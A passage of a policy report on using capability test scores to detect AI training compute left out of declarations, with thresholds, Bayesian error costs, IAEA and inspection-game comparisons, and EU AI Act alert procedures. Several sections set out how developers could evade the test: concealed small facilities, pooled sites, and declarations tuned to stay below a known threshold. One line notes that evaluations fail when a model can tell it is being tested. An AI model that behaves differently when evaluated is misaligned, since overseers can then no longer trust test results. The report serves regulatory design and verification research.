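| 10 | 50% | 94% |
| 30 | 94% | over 99% |

Even with σ halved, a developer that declared half its compute would go undetected about three times in four. Halving σ would also be hard, because it requires explaining three-quarters of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. Removing compute errors of up to a factor of 3 would lower σ only to about 0.56 (own arithmetic). Averaging over many unfamiliar tests should also lower it, but nobody has measured by how much.

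Undeclared training might be easier to detect under a treaty that froze AI research as well as compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such a treaty, including testing models for unexplained capability gains. With research frozen, the baseline should stop drifting, so a clear gain would suggest that someone had broken either the compute rules or the research rules. New models might also differ less, since fewer would benefit from secret techniques. But Scher notes that the field has no strong basis for predicting a model's capabilities from what went into it, and concludes that test results can show only that further investigation is needed.

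### How much compute a hidden facility could add

Whether a developer could use several times its declared compute depends on how many chips it could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that facilities nobody tries to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

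A state trying to hide a facility could make it harder to find, for example by generating its own power so that nothing unusual appeared in utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could be sure of finding a deliberately concealed site, whether it held 10,000 H100-equivalents or 100,000, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure for unconcealed sites rests on a single analysis, that concealment needs more study, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that outsiders don't know about.

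Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s in such a facility and runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% of their peak speed:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

If it declares another 10^25 FLOP for the same model, true compute is 4.4 times the declared figure, and the test has a 29% chance of flagging the model. The hidden chips would match the declared compute in about a month. They would have to run for nearly nine months for the chance of a flag to reach 50%, and for about five years for it to reach 90% (own arithmetic).

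The 40% utilisation is an assumption, which Scher and Thiergart use as an example of the average in training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15 to 35% for the main training runs of two Chinese developers, whose H800 chips have slower memory and slower connections between chips. At 20% utilisation, the hidden facility would add half as much compute, and the chance of a flag would fall to 18% (own arithmetic).

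The same facility's compute is much smaller relative to a larger declaration. The next table assumes 100 days at 40% of peak, a threshold of 10 and the original σ of 0.63 (own arithmetic). The declared amounts of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP are caps from the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, and 10^26 is the threshold in California and New York law.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Undeclared compute (FLOP) | Flagged if 10^24 declared | If 10^25 declared | If 10^26 declared | If 10^27 declared |
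|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 29% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 81% | 29% | 8% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 99% | 81% | 29% | 8% |

Where the table shows 6%, the developer is hardly more likely to be flagged than an honest one. The test is therefore most useful under a strict cap. The 10^24 limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A hidden facility of 10,000 chips could exceed that limit 34-fold in 100 days. But with a limit this low, even 1,000 chips would be enough for a serious violation, and satellites and the capability test would probably both miss it.

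One advantage of testing the model is that the location of the computation doesn't matter. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They describe pooling 20 such sites for one training run and suppose, for illustration, that this costs 30% more than using a single site. The state would then have 100,000 chips, with no site above 10 megawatts, the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. If the extra cost means that the same chips deliver proportionally less useful training, the chance that the test flags the run against a declared 10^25 FLOP falls only from 81% to 76% (own arithmetic).

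Getting the chips is probably not the main obstacle for a state. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million (own arithmetic). Koopmanschap and Barten start from a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that most of the rest could be traced too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A facility with 10,000 would need only 1.5% of the central estimate. These figures show that many chips move outside legal channels, but they don't show that anyone is using them for secret training. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, far fewer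 than a large hidden run would need.

### What the test cannot see

All of these probabilities assume that the developer lets someone test the model. Scher notes that capability testing can't work if development is entirely secret, although a treaty could give inspectors access to known models before deployment. The test would never flag a state that trained a model in a hidden facility and kept it for its own use. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, and he has more confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence work for dealing with them.

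The test also misses most of the compute that developers use for experiments and failed runs. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares for two Chinese developers, over slightly later periods, were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to things like trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. The gap is smaller in operations than in spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, but the amount of unseen compute is still large.

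Some of that work does eventually affect scores, because it produces better methods. The baseline then counts the improvement as efficiency, and the size of the improvement is a poor guide to how much compute the developer spent finding it. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had each needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Missing this compute doesn't matter under a rule that lets developers leave out exploratory research, but a treaty that banned such research would need another way to detect it.

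Among developers whose models inspectors can test, inefficient ones are the hardest to catch. A developer at the 10th percentile of efficiency gets about 1/6.4 as much from its compute as the average, so it could use 6.4 times its declared compute and still only match the baseline. It would have to use 64 times its declared compute to reach a threshold of 10, compared with about 1.6 times for a developer at the 90th percentile (own arithmetic). The detection formula assumes that violators are as efficient as everyone else. This may overstate their efficiency, since developers with poor methods have more need of extra compute. If violators are half as efficient as the average, the chance of catching one that used ten times its declared compute drops from 50% to 32% (own arithmetic).

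The test can miss a large omission when a model is inefficient, as GPT-4.5 illustrates. The two estimates of its training compute differ roughly tenfold. Suppose OpenAI had declared the lower one and the higher one were right, though it probably isn't. With the coefficients of Mertens and colleagues, including their adjustment for OpenAI's usual efficiency, the model's compute factor would be only 2.7, so the test would not have flagged the tenfold omission. If the model were compared with those of small developers instead, the factor would be about 28, and the test would have flagged it (own arithmetic). The adjustment that protects consistently efficient firms can therefore determine whether the test catches a large omission, and for OpenAI it is very imprecise.

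A developer can also calculate its own compute factor before anyone else does. If it knows the baseline and the threshold, it can declare just enough compute to keep the model below the threshold. For a model of average efficiency, a little over a tenth of the true compute would be enough. The European rules make this harder because the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts, when the developer has no final score. The developer could still forecast the score from smaller models and leave a margin. The detection probabilities above are too high for a developer that plans this carefully. The test will also miss undeclared compute whenever a score understates what the model can do, and Scher warns that evaluators still lack methods that work reliably when a model can tell it is being tested.

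## Where should the threshold be set, given what each error costs?

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and two of them used ten times as much training compute as declared. At an anomaly threshold of 10, a regulator should expect six or seven flags, only one of which would be a real violation. Most of the flags would be false, even with a false-positive rate of only 5.6%, because honestly declared models outnumber the others 49 to one.

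The table compares three thresholds, using the normal curve and the detection formula from earlier (own arithmetic).

| Anomaly threshold | False-positive rate | Detection probability | False flags among 98 honest models | True flags among 2 violations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 80% | 22 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 50% | 5.5 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 22% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 33% |

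The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

share of flags that are correct = (base rate × detection probability) ÷ (base rate × detection probability + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

If 2% of models involve undeclared training, and a threshold of 10 flags half of those and 5.6% of the rest, then about 15% of flagged models involve undeclared training. The calculation is (0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.056) = 0.010 ÷ 0.065.

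At a threshold of 30, the regulator misses more than three-quarters of the violations. Under the normal curve, each flag is about twice as likely to be correct as at a threshold of 10. Under the fat-tailed curve, which allows for more honestly declared models with extreme scores, about one flag in eight is correct at either threshold (own arithmetic).

Nobody knows what share of models are trained with more compute than declared. If one model in ten had ten times its declared compute, half of the flags at a threshold of 10 would be correct. If only one in 500 did, fewer than 2% would be correct. Smaller violations also make flags less reliable. If the two violators had used only twice their declared compute, about 5% of the flags would be correct (own arithmetic).

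### What each error costs

A false flag does most harm when inspectors act on it. An honest developer may have to clear itself by showing them its training data, code and logs, which its competitors also want. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. As one safeguard, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

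Frequent inspections would fall mostly on efficient developers, who would have less reason to look for better methods, or at least to release the results. They could also avoid attention by declaring more compute than they used, which would distort the baseline for everyone else.

A wrong accusation by one state against another can damage the agreement it was meant to protect, because the accused government may conclude that its rival wants a pretext for spying on its laboratories. False flags also take up inspectors' time. If an audit occupies a team for three months, the 22 false flags a year at a threshold of 3 would take up five and a half team-years annually (own arithmetic).

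When the test misses a violation, a model that should have had a risk assessment may go without one. Under European law, a developer that conceals compute to stay below 10^25 FLOP also avoids the duties to report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The harm from a miss depends on what the model can do. A tiny model tuned to a benchmark can have a very large compute factor and still be harmless, so a regulator should tolerate more false flags among highly capable models than among weak ones.

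Misses also weaken deterrence. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on inspection as a game between two parties, counts a violation as deterred if the inspected party expects to gain less from cheating than from complying. If p is the chance that inspectors prove a violation, cheating doesn't pay when

p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain from an undetected violation

With a threshold of 10, the penalty has to exceed the gain to deter a developer from using ten times its declared compute. With a threshold of 30, it has to be at least 3.5 times the gain. To deter a developer from using twice its declared compute, the penalty has to be 6.5 times the gain even with a threshold of 10. These figures assume that every flag on a violator leads to proof (own arithmetic).

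The same paper considers agreements under which inspectors must detect a violation within some critical time. The capability test can't begin until there is a model to test, so if a treaty aims to prevent a dangerous training run, the flag comes too late to stop it. The test can then help only by deterring later runs.

### From costs to a threshold

The regulator should flag a model when the expected harm from leaving it alone (the probability of undeclared training times the harm from a miss) is greater than the expected harm from flagging it (the probability that the developer is honest times the harm from a false flag).

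Those probabilities depend on the model's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common its compute factor is among violators than among honest developers. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the odds that applied before the test:

odds of undeclared training = likelihood ratio × (share undeclared ÷ share honest)

Putting the two together, the regulator should flag the model when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false flag × share honest) ÷ (cost of a miss × share undeclared)

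The normal curve turns this into an anomaly threshold. If violators use ten times their declared compute, their curve has the same shape as the honest one but sits one order of magnitude higher. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other gives

ln(likelihood ratio) = (log10(compute factor) − 0.5) ÷ 0.396

where 0.396 is the square of the standard deviation. A factor of 3.2 is equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A factor of 10 has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. With a base rate of 2%, that makes undeclared training about 7% likely, less than the 15% for all flagged models because most of those have factors above 10 (own arithmetic).

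Writing R for the right-hand side of the cost rule and solving for the threshold gives

log10(threshold) = 0.5 + 0.396 × ln(R)

Suppose a flag leads only to a letter with some questions, and a miss is 50 times as bad as sending the letter to an honest developer. With a base rate of 2%, R is 49 ÷ 50 = 0.98, and the threshold is about 3. If the flag instead leads to an audit, and a miss is only five times as bad as auditing an honest developer, R at the same base rate is 49 ÷ 5 = 9.8, and the threshold is about 25.

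The thresholds are just as sensitive to the base rate (own arithmetic).

| Base rate | Threshold if a miss costs 50 times as much as a false flag | Threshold if a miss costs 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 5 |
| 2% | 3 | 25 |
| 0.2% | 26 | 210 |

A threshold of 0.7 is below the average score, so the regulator would question most developers. At the other extreme, a regulator that believes only one release in 500 involves a violation would almost never order an audit because of a score. Improving the baseline won't settle which threshold to use, because that depends on how common cheating is and how much harm it does.

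### Questions, audits and sanctions

Wasil and colleagues leave open how states could make their responses proportionate to a violation. Weighing the harm from each error suggests a similar principle for suspected violations: the more a response would harm an honest developer, the stronger the evidence should be.

Banks in the United States already use a low first threshold. They file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a government agency, and a report is a reason to look further rather than a finding of guilt. Wasil and colleagues describe one report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

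A regulator could likewise begin by asking the developer in writing for the numbers of parameters and tokens, the chip-hours for each stage of training, the sources of the training text and any parent model used in distillation. The answers should resolve many false flags, since a developer that distilled a larger model can say so and provide the records.

The comparison between a graded system and a single threshold uses the same 100 releases and two violations. It assumes that questioning an honest developer costs 1 unit, auditing one costs 10, and missing a violation costs 50. It also assumes that an audit uncovers every violation. In the graded system, the regulator questions developers with factors between 5 and 30 and audits those above 30. The result depends on how revealing the answers are, so the table includes two cases. In the first, questioning exposes 80% of the violators questioned,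 and only 2% of the honest developers questioned fail to satisfy the regulator and are audited. In the second, the answers are less revealing, and the figures are 50% and 10%. The costs and percentages are illustrative assumptions, and the results are this report's own calculations.

| Rule | Honest developers questioned | Honest developers audited | Violations missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
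| Audit above 10 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 105 |
| Audit above 30 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 87 |
| Question above 5, audit above 30, revealing answers | 12 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 65 |
| Question above 5, audit above 30, uninformative answers | 12 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 88 |

Informative answers cut the total cost by a quarter compared with the better single threshold, but uninformative answers don't reduce it at all. The regulator should therefore ask for material that is hard to invent, such as time-stamped logs and copies of the model saved during training, rather than just a restatement of the declaration.

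No compute factor is high enough to justify a sanction on its own. On the normal curve, with a base rate of 2%, a regulator would need a factor of about 1,600 to be 95% sure that the developer had used ten times its declared compute. On the fat-tailed curve, it could never be that sure. The likelihood ratio peaks at about 9, at a factor of about 31, so the probability of a violation never rises above 16%. The ratio falls at higher factors because an extreme score is about as likely to come from extraordinary efficiency as from strong efficiency combined with hidden compute. If violators had used 100 times their declared compute, the probability would still peak at only slightly more than half (own arithmetic).

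For DeepSeek-V3, with its factor of about 180, a tenfold omission is 63% likely under the normal curve and 12% likely under the fat-tailed curve, at the same base rate (own arithmetic). Nobody can check which curve is right, so a penalty should not depend on the choice.

The fat-tailed curve also weakens the case for an automatic audit. The audit in the earlier example needed a likelihood ratio of 9.8, and this curve peaks just below that. A cautious regulator would therefore send a question first, even when the factor is above 30, and then audit unless the answer explains the excess.

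### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states don't divert material from civilian plants to weapons, and it has to do this with imperfect measurements. Its glossary of safeguards terms defines "material unaccounted for", or MUF, as the difference between the stock that a plant's books imply and the stock on hand:

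MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a site stores only countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other value calls for an investigation. In plants that process material in bulk, some discrepancy is normal because every measurement has an error. The IAEA combines these errors into a standard deviation for MUF and tests whether they could explain the observed value. It usually sets the threshold at two or three standard deviations, depending on how many false alarms it is willing to accept. The glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability, which is chosen before the test.

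The expected error in accounting for nuclear material is about 0.2% of the material at an enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. Even 1% can be too much, because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that it can't rule out the making of a bomb. If a plant handles 800 kilograms between two stock-takes, one standard deviation is also 8 kilograms. A 1% false-alarm rate then puts the alarm threshold at about 19 kilograms, and the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms is only 9% (own arithmetic). The IAEA therefore supplements accounting with seals, cameras and inspections.

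The IAEA commonly aims for detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90% in its sampling plans, though the probability it achieves can be lower. A regulator of language models that accepted a 1% false-positive rate would need an anomaly threshold of about 29. At that threshold, true compute would have to be 9 times the declared figure for a 20% chance of detection, 29 times for 50% and about 190 times for 90% (own arithmetic).

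The IAEA also responds in steps, beginning with an issue that needs clarification. It calls an inconsistency in the records a "discrepancy" and a statistically significant gap in the material balance a "possible anomaly". The state can offer an innocent explanation at each step. If the IAEA finds the state's information and explanations inadequate, it can carry out a special inspection, which goes beyond routine ones. Under "managed access", the state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, provided inspectors can still do their work. An audit of a flagged developer could follow the same pattern, for example by letting inspectors run checks on the training data without taking a copy.

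The glossary describes two tricks that have close equivalents in compute declarations. In "diversion into MUF", a plant operator removes material and counts on measurement error to hide the loss. A developer could similarly leave out just enough compute to stay below the threshold. "MUF tuners" are entries in the books, such as discarded waste, that an operator can use to adjust the balance if nobody verifies them. European counting rules make a similar adjustment possible because they let developers leave out exploratory research. A developer could label part of a training run as research, and if an inspector accepted the label, the declaration would add up.

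The comparison fails in several ways. A plant can't create more uranium by improving its methods, so a perfectly measured balance at an honest plant would be zero, but no law fixes how much capability a developer should get from a given amount of compute. The error is about 1% for a plutonium plant, but a factor of 4.3 for the efficiency of a typical model. IAEA inspectors can also measure the material themselves, whereas someone who tests a finished model has no second measurement of the compute.

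Repeated measurement also helps the IAEA more than it would help a regulator. If an operator diverts a little material each year, the cumulative MUF grows while random errors partly cancel out. A regulator could add up a developer's residuals over several releases, but lasting differences in efficiency would add up as well. The IAEA has the same problem with systematic errors, which stay constant between measurements, so repetition doesn't reduce them.

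### What changes when developers know the threshold

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from the fact that an inspected party can manipulate the data to conceal a violation, whereas a statistical test treats the data as given. The inspector therefore has to choose a test with the other side's best response in mind.

Suppose a developer of average efficiency knows that the threshold is 10 and can forecast its compute factor with a standard error of 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.6. If it accepts a 5% chance of being flagged, it can use 4.7 times its declared compute. If the regulator switches to tests the developer has never seen, and this doubles the standard error, the developer can use only 2.2 times its declared compute at the same risk (own arithmetic). Keeping the test questions secret therefore limits undeclared training by making the compute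 factor harder to forecast, as well as preventing developers from training on the questions.

Another remedy is to audit some models at random, whatever their scores. A developer can't plan around a lottery. If a share r of all models undergoes an audit, and audits always uncover violations, cheating stops paying when

r > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

With a penalty nine times the gain, auditing 10% of models is enough, but about ten audits of honest developers would cost 98 in the units used earlier, almost as much as missing both violations. With a penalty 49 times the gain, the regulator would need to audit only 2% (own arithmetic).

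Unlike the capability test, random audits would also supply models with verified compute for the baseline and measure the base rate, on which every threshold depends. Measuring the base rate would take time, since a regulator would need about 150 random audits without a single violation to be 95% confident that it is below 2% (own arithmetic).

Announcing the audit rate matters as much as choosing it. If every developer complies, audits find nothing, and the regulator is tempted to save money by stopping them. Developers who expect this will start to cheat. Avenhaus and colleagues show that inspection games like this one are naturally suited to what they call leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. A regulator that publicly commits to a high enough rate can deter violations even though most of its audits will find nothing wrong.

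### The case for one public threshold

A single published number has advantages. Developers know in advance what will happen and can prepare their records, small firms get the same treatment as large ones, and courts can check whether the regulator followed its own rule. A fixed number also makes it harder for a government to harass a foreign competitor. Under a graded system, officials have to judge whether an answer is satisfactory, and they may hold some developers to a lower standard than others.

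Most of these advantages come from publishing a rule, though, and a graded rule can be public too. The regulator could publish the method for calculating the compute factor, the thresholds that trigger a question or an audit, the records it will ask for and the share of models it audits at random. It could keep secret the test questions and the names of the models it picks for random audits. The IAEA does something similar at fuel plants, where operators know that short-notice random inspections will happen but not when.

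Even if published, a fixed threshold has two weaknesses. Every flag leads to the same consequence, so the threshold is either too high for triggering a question or too low for triggering an audit. It also goes out of date as training methods improve. The rule should therefore set a schedule for refitting the baseline and let the scores that trigger a flag move with it.

Given the figures above, a regulator could reasonably start by asking questions at a compute factor of about 5 and auditing by default at about 30, with lower thresholds for the most capable models. Both numbers assume a base rate of about 2%, and the regulator should revise them once random audits give it a better estimate of that rate.

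### Adding other evidence

Other evidence can compensate when the residual alone is too weak as evidence of undeclared training. Under Bayes' rule, the regulator can multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, provided the pieces are independent.

Suppose a model flagged at a threshold of 10 has a 15% chance of being a real violation. Inspectors then find chips that the developer can't account for, and such gaps turn up for 30% of violators and 3% of honest developers. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the probability rises to 65%. If an employee also reports a hidden training run, and credible reports of this kind are 40 times as common among violators, it rises to 99%. Evidence can also clear a developer. Suppose inspectors instead rerun parts of the training and find that the results match the logs, which would happen with 95% of honest developers and 10% of violators.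 The probability then falls from 15% to about 2%, which is about what it was before the model was flagged (own arithmetic, with invented likelihoods).

Multiplying is misleading when two pieces of evidence share a cause. Flags on two similar benchmarks count as little more than one flag, because an efficient developer would trigger both. A rumour about secret chips is also not independent of a flag if it began with people who were surprised by the model's score.

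Wasil and colleagues suggest several sources of evidence that don't depend on the model. Customs records might show a region importing far more advanced chips than its declared facilities need. A data centre's energy use gives a rough estimate of how many operations it performed, though this would probably reveal only large violations. Whistleblowers can give more specific information, and governments can pay them for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives informants 10 to 30% of the resulting sanctions. In 2018 it awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, for which the company had agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016.

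Chip records can give reason to suspect a developer, but they are less useful for clearing one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips to the facilities that house them, far fewer than it could trace to an owner. A developer might therefore be running undeclared training elsewhere even if the records for its known sites show nothing suspicious.

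Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, can put an upper limit on undeclared training at known sites. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify it, partly by rerunning some of the work, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s and declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a flagged model. Over a year, at 40% of peak speed, its chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% could have added at most 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. True compute is then at most 1.8 times the declared figure, so hidden training at that site can't explain a factor of 10. But the total could still be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the chip-hours (own arithmetic).

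A developer may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that a party that refuses verification is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make refusal a violation in itself. The IAEA's examples of possible anomalies also include denying inspectors access they are entitled to. Such a rule gives a regulator firmer grounds for a sanction than any residual could, since the regulator only has to prove that the developer withheld the records.

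### Alerts from the European scientific panel

The EU's AI Act already has a procedure that suits this kind of evidence. A panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires only that the panel have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. An undeclared run that took a model past 10^25 FLOP would fall under the second ground. The provision came into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

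The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. For a capability anomaly, those facts would include the declared compute, the scores, the baseline and its date, the compute factor, and the false-positive rate at that factor. It would also help to list the innocent explanations the panel examined, such as distillation or training towards the test.

The European Commission's *Recital 163* provides for the panel to ask the Commission to require documents or information from a provider, which the panel can do without first sending an alert. This request could serve as the written question at the lower threshold, and the panel could then send an alert only if the answer is unconvincing.

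The panel can issue an alert only if at least a simple majority of its members agree, because of the consequences it could have for the provider, according to the copy of the implementing regulation published by Springlex (2025). The European Commission has recruited 60 experts, so at least 31 would have to agree. The vote protects developers from one expert's mistaken suspicion, but it protects them less from a faulty baseline if all 60 experts rely on the same one.

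The Commission may respond to an alert by informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and then using its supervisory powers to assess the matter. An alert imposes no penalty by itself, so the panel can issue one based on a residual without proving that the developer misreported its compute.
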